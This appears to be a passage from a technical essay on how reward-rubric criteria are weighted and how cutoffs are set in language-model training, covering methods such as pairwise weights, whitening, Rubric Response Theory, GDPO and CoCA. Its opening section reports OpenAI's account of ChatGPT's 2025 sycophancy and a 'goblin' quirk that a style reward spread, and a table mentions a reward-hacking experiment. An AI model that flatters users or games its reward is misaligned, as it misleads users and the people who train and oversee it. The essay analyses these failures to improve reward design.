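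These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI therefore told the model in Codex's system prompt not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that this instruction appeared twice in the published prompt. OpenAI's account from April 2026 gives no results for a model trained after OpenAI changed both the reward and the data, so it doesn't show how well the fix worked.

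### A failure of balance and a failure of taste

The two incidents needed different fixes. By OpenAI's account, its primary signal still discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, but other influences had become too strong, so changing the weights could have restored the balance. The goblins came from a single style reward that favoured a surface feature often found alongside playfulness. Lowering that reward's weight would have slowed the spread of goblins, but it would also have rewarded playfulness less. The fix was a better measure of wit, which the taste criteria in Kimi K2 and Meta's writing study also need.

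OpenAI hasn't published the weights in either case. It doesn't identify the primary signal that restrained sycophancy or explain how it converted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings into a reward. It also doesn't say whether the Nerdy reward came from a written rubric, a preference model or something else. Without these details, outsiders can't calculate how much influence any signal had or check whether a different weight would have prevented either problem.

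OpenAI also does not report retraining either model with only the suspected signal removed. It calls its explanation of the sycophancy an early assessment, and several changes happened at once. The evidence implicating the Nerdy reward is stronger because the audit, the concentration in one setting and the parallel rise during training all point to it. Separating its effect from that of the reused answers would still require a controlled run. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which has co-authors at OpenAI and Anthropic, proposes a formal framework for measuring how much each training pressure contributes to the spread of a trait.

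## How the cases set weights and cutoffs, and what difference it made

Most developers set the weights by hand or let a language model choose them. Few trained a second model with different weights for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much the weights mattered, even where they were published. OpenAI did not publish the weights involved in the ChatGPT incidents.

| Case | Who set the weights | How verdicts became a score | Cutoff and its basis | Check afterwards |
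|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Hugging Face, one point each | Judge added up the points | 3 out of 5, from short training runs | Longer training run, benchmarks |
| OpenAI's rule-based rewards | A program, fitted to ranked answers | Weighted sum plus helpfulness reward | None | Comparison with hand-set weights, blind ratings |
| Scale AI's per-question rubrics | Researchers, by hand, for four labels | Weighted sum or one overall rating | None | Retraining without the labels |
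| Checklists for training pairs | A Qwen model, from 0 to 100 | Weighted average | Top 40% of pairs, compared with other shares | Comparison with reward models |
| Meta's AdvancedIF | Nobody, all criteria equal | Reward only for meeting all of them | Every criterion, compared with partial credit | Benchmark with a different judge |
| RubricHub | Language models | Weighted share of criteria met | Over 60% for fine-tuning examples, no other value tested | Benchmarks, one with an answer key |
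| Kimi K2 | No numerical weights | Judge compared answers in pairs | None | Benchmarks, user votes |
| Meta's writing study | A language model, guided by expert writing | Weighted average with a cap for violations | None | Unused rubrics, 38 human comparisons |
| Scale AI's reward-hacking experiment | RubricHub's weights | Weighted sum | None | Three other judges, with and without the rubric |
| Scale AI's online rubrics | People, then o3-mini for added criteria | Weighted sum | None | Human-written test rubrics |
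| ChatGPT, April 2025 | OpenAI, unpublished | Several weighted signals | Unpublished | Trial that relied on similar user feedback |

Where developers compared weights, the effect was often small. OpenAI's fitted weights barely beat hand-set ones on overall safety and usefulness, although they produced much better-phrased refusals. Scale AI's model did no worse without importance labels. That result casts some doubt on the view of Gunjal and colleagues, who list weighting by importance as one of the four requirements of a good rubric and insist that factual correctness must outweigh clarity of style.

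### The written weight and the working weight

Part of the explanation is that a criterion's assigned weight differs from its influence in training. In GRPO, a criterion has no effect if all the answers in a group meet it or all fail it. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that between 52% and 81% of criteria got the same verdict on every answer in a group.

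When verdicts do differ, a criterion's influence depends on how evenly it divides the answers. If the criteria are independent, each one contributes to the variance of the reward (the square of its standard deviation) by

weight² × p × (1 − p)

where p is the criterion's pass rate, the share of answers that meet it.

| Weight | Pass rate | Contribution to variance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% | 25 × 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.49 |
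| 2 | 50% | 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.00 |
| 5 | 50% | 25 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25 |

A criterion with weight 2 can therefore account for twice as much of the variation in reward as one with weight 5. If 98% of answers meet the heavier criterion, all the answers meet it in 85% of groups of eight. Its weight still matters in the other groups, where an answer that fails it loses 5 points and usually gets the lowest reward. This discourages the model from unlearning something it already does well.

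Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* that models already meet many important criteria and can't yet meet many others. Their method, POW3R, keeps the human weights for evaluation, but during training it gives more weight to criteria that some of the model's current answers meet and others don't. It beat the fixed weights in 24 of 30 comparisons and reached the same level in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps. In Yazdani and colleagues' tests, POW3R scored 0.9 points higher than the usual sum. The Rubric Dropout team got a worse result when it favoured such criteria, so the approach isn't reliably better.

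### Overlapping criteria

The variance formula assumes that the criteria are independent, which is true of few rubrics. Suppose two criteria each have weight 1 and a pass rate of 50%. If they are independent, each adds 0.25 to the variance, for a total of 0.5. If they are the same requirement in different words, an answer meets both or neither, so they act as one criterion with weight 2 and add 1.0. Three copies add 2.25, nine times as much as one.

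*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers about whether to extend working or opening hours. One answer explains both the benefits and the drawbacks. The other mainly makes a recommendation, but it scores higher because three of the rubric's criteria reward making a recommendation. The two overcorrection criteria in the bicarbonate rubric caused the same problem.

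One remedy is to fix the weight of each category before writing the criteria. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of AI agents that build financial spreadsheets, has 129 criteria in categories with fixed total weights. Adding ten more formatting checks would divide the formatting category's weight among more criteria without increasing it. When some criteria don't apply to a task, their weight goes to the others in the same category. Individual criteria range from 0.08% of the total, for the right file extension, to 10.36%, for the accuracy of the final calculation. The developers still set the category weights by judgement, and criteria in different categories can overlap.

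### Equal weights

Psychologists studied how much weights matter long before developers used them in AI training. In *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, Wainer (1976) proved that under very general conditions equal weights can replace the fitted weights in a regression with almost no loss of accuracy on the original data, and showed that equal weights are more robust. In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, Dawes (1979) presented evidence that even formulas with equal or intuitive weights predict numerical outcomes better than clinicians' intuition. One of his examples used equal weights to help choose a bullet for the Denver police.

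A short calculation shows why the loss is so small. If criteria are independent and their verdicts vary equally, the correlation between the weighted score and the unweighted one is

sum of weights ÷ √(number of criteria × sum of squared weights)

For the seven weights in the bicarbonate rubric, the correlation between the weighted and equally weighted scores is 5.3 ÷ √(7 × 4.37), or 0.96. The two scores would rank most answers in nearly the same order, which may be why Scale AI's importance labels made so little difference. The correlation is higher if good answers tend to meet all the criteria together. But with one criterion of weight 10 and six of weight 1, it falls to 0.59, so equal weights are a poor substitute when one requirement matters far more than the rest.

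The result also depends on two conditions. According to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's summary of Dawes, quoted in The Endeavour's *Robustness of equal weights* (2013), each score must have some validity for predicting the outcome, and all the scores must be on comparable scales. Meta-rater's equal weighting violated the first condition by including three scores that should have had almost no weight. Rubrics often violate the second, because a criterion that nearly every answer meets varies much less than one that half of them meet.

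On the other hand, using equal weights loses less if the alternative weights are poor. Aich and colleagues found an average rank correlation of only about 0.2 between the weights in expert-written rubrics and a five-member panel's ratings of how essential each criterion was. Automatic checks are unlikely to catch this mismatch, since only one of the team's 17 measures of rubric quality uses the weights.

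A more serious difference is that a model in reinforcement learning changes in response to the formula that scores it, unlike the cases whose outcomes a regression predicts. Suppose a model can meet two minor criteria by dropping an essential one. It gains a point if all three have equal weight, but loses three if the essential criterion has a weight of 5 and the others 1 each. If few of its early answers involve this trade, the two scores will agree closely at first. Training on the equally weighted score then makes the trade more common.

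### Weights from pairwise comparisons

Yang and colleagues tested equal weights both on existing answers and in training. They also developed an alternative in which a language model compares criteria instead of assigning them numbers:

1. GPT-4.1 reads the question and the rubric, then says which of two criteria matters more, or that neither does.
2. It compares the same pair again in the opposite order. The program counts the result only if both answers agree.
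3. The program records each win as a fixed ratio, such as 3 to 1, and each tie as 1 to 1.
4. It calculates the weights that come closest to all these ratios, using a method that Saaty published in 1977.
5. If the comparisons contradict one another too much, GPT-4.1 repeats them with its earlier reasons in view.

With a ratio of 3, if criterion A beats B and C, and B ties with C, the weights are 60%, 20% and 20%. If B also beats C, no set of weights fits exactly, because A would have to be both three times and nine times as important as C. The method then gives 58%, 28% and 14%. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all three get equal weights.

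The first results column below shows how often the weighted score picked the better answer, averaged over six sets of answer pairs. Every method used the same criteria and verdicts. The other columns show length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rates after GRPO training with each kind of weight.

| Weights | Better answer picked (%) | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 16.7 | 30.1 | 42.1 |
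| Equal | 73.0 | 19.1 | 33.8 | 43.7 |
| Corrected for correlation | 74.7 | 20.4 | 36.5 | 45.8 |
| Assigned directly, averaged over several attempts | 74.5 | 22.7 | 36.2 | 45.1 |
| From pairwise comparisons | 75.7 | 23.5 | 37.7 | 46.4 |

The older result holds up fairly well on existing answers, where equal weights were less than 3 points behind the best method and weights that GPT-4.1 assigned in a single attempt averaged only 73.2%. The choice of weights mattered more in training, where pairwise weights raised the win rate two to three times as much as equal weights did. A language model judged the wins, but the methods ranked in much the same order on the other benchmarks, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

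The advantage of pairwise weights over other unequal weights is less certain. Yang and colleagues chose the ratio and the threshold for contradictions separately for each set of answer pairs, which favours their method, though any ratio of 2 or more still beat the correlation-corrected weights on average. Asking for all the comparisons at once cut accuracy on one set from 78.3% to 75.8%, slightly below the accuracy of equal weights. The method therefore needs many separate questions: 650 per round for a rubric with 26 criteria, the average in Scale AI's reward-hacking experiment. Developers need to do this only once per prompt. However, in a field such as medicine, GPT-4.1's judgments about which criterion matters more may be unreliable.

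### Correcting for correlation

The correlation-corrected weights in the table come from Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*. They show mathematically that the chance of ranking two answers wrongly has an upper limit, which falls as this ratio rises:

(total useful signal)² ÷ variance of the total error

Suppose three criteria each carry a signal of 1 and an error variance of 1, but two of them are duplicates with identical errors, independent of the third's. With equal weights, the ratio of squared signal to error variance is 3² ÷ (2² + 1) = 1.8. Halving the weight of each duplicate raises the ratio to 2² ÷ 2 = 2, the same as dropping one of them. The second duplicate adds no information, and including it at full weight makes the score slightly worse than leaving it out.

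Their method, called whitening, lowers the weights of criteria according to how strongly their verdicts correlate across a sample of answers. In the simplest case, if two criteria correlate at 0.8 and a third is unrelated to them, each of the two gets 75% of the third's weight. This only partly corrects for the correlation, since the ratio above would be highest if each got 56%.

Shen and colleagues compared three sets of weights for the same refined criteria, with GPT-4o as judge. On 350 difficult pairs from JudgeBench, accuracy was 70.0% with equal weights, 72.4% with weights from a language model and 73.3% after the correction, which added a gain of only about three pairs. On more than 10,000 human preferences, accuracy was 71.2%, 72.6% and 73.7%, which is much stronger evidence of a real but modest gain. The choice of criteria made a far larger difference. On JudgeBench, accuracy was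 42.9% with rubrics that a model wrote from the question alone, which was worse than with no rubric.

Shen and colleagues estimate the correlations from answers with no record of which are better, so they can't tell whether two criteria correlate because they repeat each other or because good answers tend to meet both. In the second case, agreement between the criteria is useful evidence, and the correction discards some of it by lowering their weights. This weakness is hard to see from the theory.

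### Rubric Response Theory

Yazdani and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, start from the opposite assumption. In September 2026 they proposed Rubric Response Theory, which treats agreement between criteria as a sign of an underlying quality. It borrows from item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a student's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers instead of adding up marks. Each criterion has two properties. Its difficulty is the quality at which an answer has a 50% chance of meeting it. Its discrimination says how sharply that chance rises with quality:

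chance of meeting the criterion = Φ(discrimination × (quality − difficulty))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1.

A small network predicts both properties from the wording of the prompt and the criterion. The program then estimates an answer's quality as the value that best explains all the verdicts on it, assuming that most answers are near average. GRPO uses this estimate as the reward. After each training step, the program updates the network with the new verdicts.

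In an invented example, three criteria have equal weight, equal discrimination, and difficulties of −1, 0 and 1. Quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Criteria met | Usual score | Estimated quality |
|---|---|---|
| Easy and medium | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Medium and hard | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Hard only | 0.33 | −0.25 |
| Easy only | 0.33 | −0.34 |

The usual sum gives the first two answers the same score. The estimate ranks the second one lower because that answer lacks something nearly every decent answer includes. Of the two weak answers, the one that meets the hard criterion ranks higher. Yazdani and colleagues also prove that, in their model, no fixed set of points is best at every level of quality if the criteria differ in these properties.

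With Qwen3.5-4B, this reward raised the average share of criteria met by 1.7 points over the usual sum. The difference was only −0.2 and +0.1 points with two other models, and each setting had only one training run, so the improvement may not be general. Answers were 11% to 48% shorter across all three models, which may be more valuable because rubric rewards can encourage a lot of padding.

The method can also reduce the amount of judging. It estimates which criteria would reveal most about the current answers and asks the judge about those first. When the judge assessed half the criteria, the score stayed within 0.1 points of the usual method's score with all of them. Each training step took 24% to 29% less time than with full judging.

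Yazdani and colleagues checked their main assumption by accounting for estimated quality, which removed 73% to 85% of the dependence between criteria. Most of what remained was between criteria with similar wording. These results suggest that whitening treats a good deal of useful agreement as repetition.

Rubric Response Theory ignores the written weights and favors criteria that reveal more about an answer's general quality, which aren't necessarily the most important ones. For example, whether a medical answer warns against a fatal drug combination may have little to do with its general quality, so the warning would count for little. The method suits rubrics whose criteria all measure one quality. For rubrics whose criteria conflict, such as brevity and completeness, the paper suggests estimating several qualities.

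### GDPO

A related problem arises when developers add separate rewards together, such as one for correctness and one for length. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, NVIDIA, January 2026) shows how GRPO then discards information about the individual rewards. Suppose two rewards are each 0 or 1 and a group has two answers. If one answer earns both rewards and the other earns neither, the totals are 2 and 0. If the better answer earns only one reward and the other still earns neither, the totals are 1 and 0. GRPO divides by the spread of the totals, so the answers get the same advantages in both cases.

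GDPO subtracts the mean and divides by the spread for each reward separately, then adds the results. An answer that earns both rewards now gets twice the advantage of one that earns a single reward. GDPO then rescales the totals across the batch so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

GDPO gives each reward the same spread before applying the weights, so each reward's actual influence is closer to its written weight. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music into short programs, notes that without GDPO, the rewards that vary most can dominate. With five training runs per method, GDPO raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy at using software tools from 30.2% to 32.8%, and how often it used the required format correctly from 76.3% to 80.7%.

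When a rubric has many criteria, GDPO's division by each criterion's standard deviation can give rare failures too much weight. If only one answer in a group of eight fails a criterion, its score is 2.6 standard deviations below the mean, whereas every answer is just 1 away when the group splits evenly. If the judge was wrong about that single failure, GDPO magnifies the mistake. Liu and colleagues tested GDPO with at most three rewards, all of which a program could check.

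The GDPO paper describes an experiment on weights that is relevant even to developers who don't use GDPO. A 7-billion-parameter model was trained on mathematics, with a correctness reward of weight 1 and a reward for staying under 4,000 tokens. Cutting the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on a hard mathematics exam by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only when the weight was cut to 0.25. This is probably because the model learned to keep its answers short within about the first 100 steps. After that, nearly every answer earned the length reward, so its weight made little difference.

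Rewarding brevity only when the answer was correct worked better. With GDPO, accuracy on the exam rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Changing the length weight then had the expected effect. Liu and colleagues' results agree with the earlier finding that a conditional reward prevented a mathematics model from guessing. They also suggest that developers should decide which rewards depend on which before adjusting any numbers.

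### CoCA

All these methods still give each answer a single overall advantage, which GRPO applies to every word. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *CoCA*, instead divide the advantage among the criteria. Each criterion's credit is

weight × (verdict − group's average verdict) ÷ sum of weights

In a hypothetical group of four answers, one answer is the only one to meet criterion X (weight 3) and the only one to fail criterion Y (weight 2). Its credit is 3 × 0.75 ÷ 5 = +0.45 for X and −2 × 0.75 ÷ 5 = −0.30 for Y. Ordinary training adds these and applies the total, +0.15, to the whole answer, which makes even the sentence that broke Y more likely.

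CoCA keeps the written weights but directs the credit for each criterion to the words that criterion concerns. To find those words, it runs the model on the answer with and without the criterion in the prompt and measures how much the predictions for each next word change. Words where the predictions change most get more of the credit. To limit computation, it does this only for the two criteria with the largest credits in each answer.

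With Qwen3-8B, the average over seven medical and scientific benchmarks was 55.3% before training, 60.3% after ordinary rubric training and 64.5% with CoCA. POW3R, which changes the weights, reached 61.1%. On MedQA, a medical exam with an answer key, CoCA scored 77.6%, compared with 73.8% for ordinary rubric training, so it doesn't only raise the judge's scores. When Zhu and colleagues gave the same amounts of credit to randomly chosen words, the average was 53.1%, lower than before training. In about half of the answers, at least one criterion's credit had the opposite sign to the overall advantage. Some problems that seem to be caused by bad weights may therefore come from spreading a reasonable score over the wrong words.

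### Four ways to choose a cutoff

A score of 0.6 has no fixed meaning, so a cutoff needs its own justification. The most direct method is to train small models on data filtered at several cutoffs and choose the cutoff that works best. Hugging Face did this for web pages, and Reflection chose the reward cutoff for Beam's professional tasks in a similar way. Reflection also found that longer training runs needed more of the text kept, so a cutoff chosen from a short run tends to be too strict for a longer one.

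Keeping a fixed share, such as the top 40% of checklist pairs, guarantees a known amount of data, and the selection stays the same if a judge raises every score by the same amount. With an absolute cutoff, changing the judge could move many answers across the cutoff, because some judges give much higher scores than others, as the HealthBench scores showed. However, a fixed share keeps the best 40% of a poor collection and discards good examples from an excellent one.

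Examination boards often ask experts instead. In the Angoff method, named after the psychometrician William Angoff, a panel imagines a candidate who only just deserves to pass and estimates that candidate's chance of getting each question right. For the rice rubric at the start, experts might decide that a barely acceptable answer has a 95% chance of telling the user to throw the rice away, a 40% chance of explaining why reheating doesn't help and a 30% chance of giving storage advice. The cutoff would be

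(5 × 0.95 + 3 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.3) ÷ 10 = 0.655

Answer A, with 0.7, passes and answer B, with 0.5, fails.

None of the developers in the table describes setting a cutoff this way. This method would suit per-prompt rubrics because it gives a hard rubric a lower cutoff than an easy one. But asking a panel about tens of thousands of rubrics would be far too expensive, and experts who disagree about quality will also disagree about where the borderline is. An answer that experts would barely pass may still be useful training data, so the method fits a safety requirement better than a filter for pretraining text.

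The remaining option is to use a round number as the cutoff. RubricHub uses 60% for every subject. This is simple and may well be reasonable, but a single cutoff tends to drop the questions with the hardest rubrics, so the fine-tuning examples over-represent questions that the model writing the answers already handles well.

### Selecting on a noisy score

Whatever its basis, a strict cutoff selects partly for the judge's mistakes. Suppose the quality of texts varies around a mean of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the judge's errors are independent of quality and have the same spread, and both follow a normal distribution. The score is quality plus error. On average, the true quality of a text with a given score is

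score × quality variance ÷ (quality variance + error variance)

With equal variances, this is half the score.

| Texts kept | Average score | Average true quality | True quality with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 40% | 1.37 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Top 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 | 1.75 |
| Top 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 2.67 |

The top 10% of texts score on average 2.48 above the mean but are only 1.24 better in true quality, because half of their lead comes from scoring errors that happened to favor them. A developer who judges the filter by the scores of the selected texts will therefore overrate it. Those texts need to be scored again by a different judge or, better, by people.

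Better scoring can raise quality more than a stricter cutoff does. If the developer averages four scores with independent errors, the error variance falls to a quarter and the true quality of the top 10% rises to 1.57. With single scores, reaching that quality would mean keeping only the top 3.4%, about a third as much data. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that all four scores share. If a judge always overrates confident writing, a stricter cutoff increases the share of confident writing in the data that is kept.

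### When to use a veto or tiers

Some faults should disqualify an answer whatever else it contains. In the bicarbonate example, a veto on the dose ranks the brief, correct answer first, because the answer with no dose and the one recommending five times the correct dose both score zero. The veto doesn't need a weight, and it still works if someone adds ten minor criteria.

Hugging Face's *Rubrics*, a guide to its OpenEnv tools for training environments, offers such rules as standard components. In one example, a program gets no reward unless it compiles and passes at least half of its tests. A program that meets both conditions gets a score weighted 70% on tests and 30% on style. A program with perfect style that passed 40% of the tests would score 0.58 under the weighted sum alone, but it scores zero under the combined rule. Running the compilation and test checks first also saves the cost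 of having a judge assess the style of code that doesn't run.

Under that rule, the score with perfect style jumps from 0 to 0.65 when the share of tests passed reaches half. The jump does no harm when a program counts the tests, but a judge could cause the same jump by misjudging a borderline case. Each extra veto adds to this risk, as each extra criterion does under an all-or-nothing reward. *V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trains a model to describe images, reserves vetoes for pitfalls. A response with a confirmed pitfall, such as an invented object, loses its credit for the other criteria and for the final answer. For missing details, *V-Rubrics* uses partial credit, scaled separately for each criterion much as in GDPO.

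Tiers are better when quality varies gradually and the developer can use texts in different amounts. In the noisy example, texts with scores of 2.0 and 1.9 differ by only 0.05 in expected quality, yet a cutoff between them keeps one and discards the other. Showing the model the best texts twice and the middling ones once makes such errors less harmful, because a text in the wrong tier appears slightly too often or too rarely instead of being dropped. Reflection's tapered tiers brought a modest gain of this kind. A plain cutoff still makes sense when there is more good text than the model can use, because there is little reason to include borderline texts.
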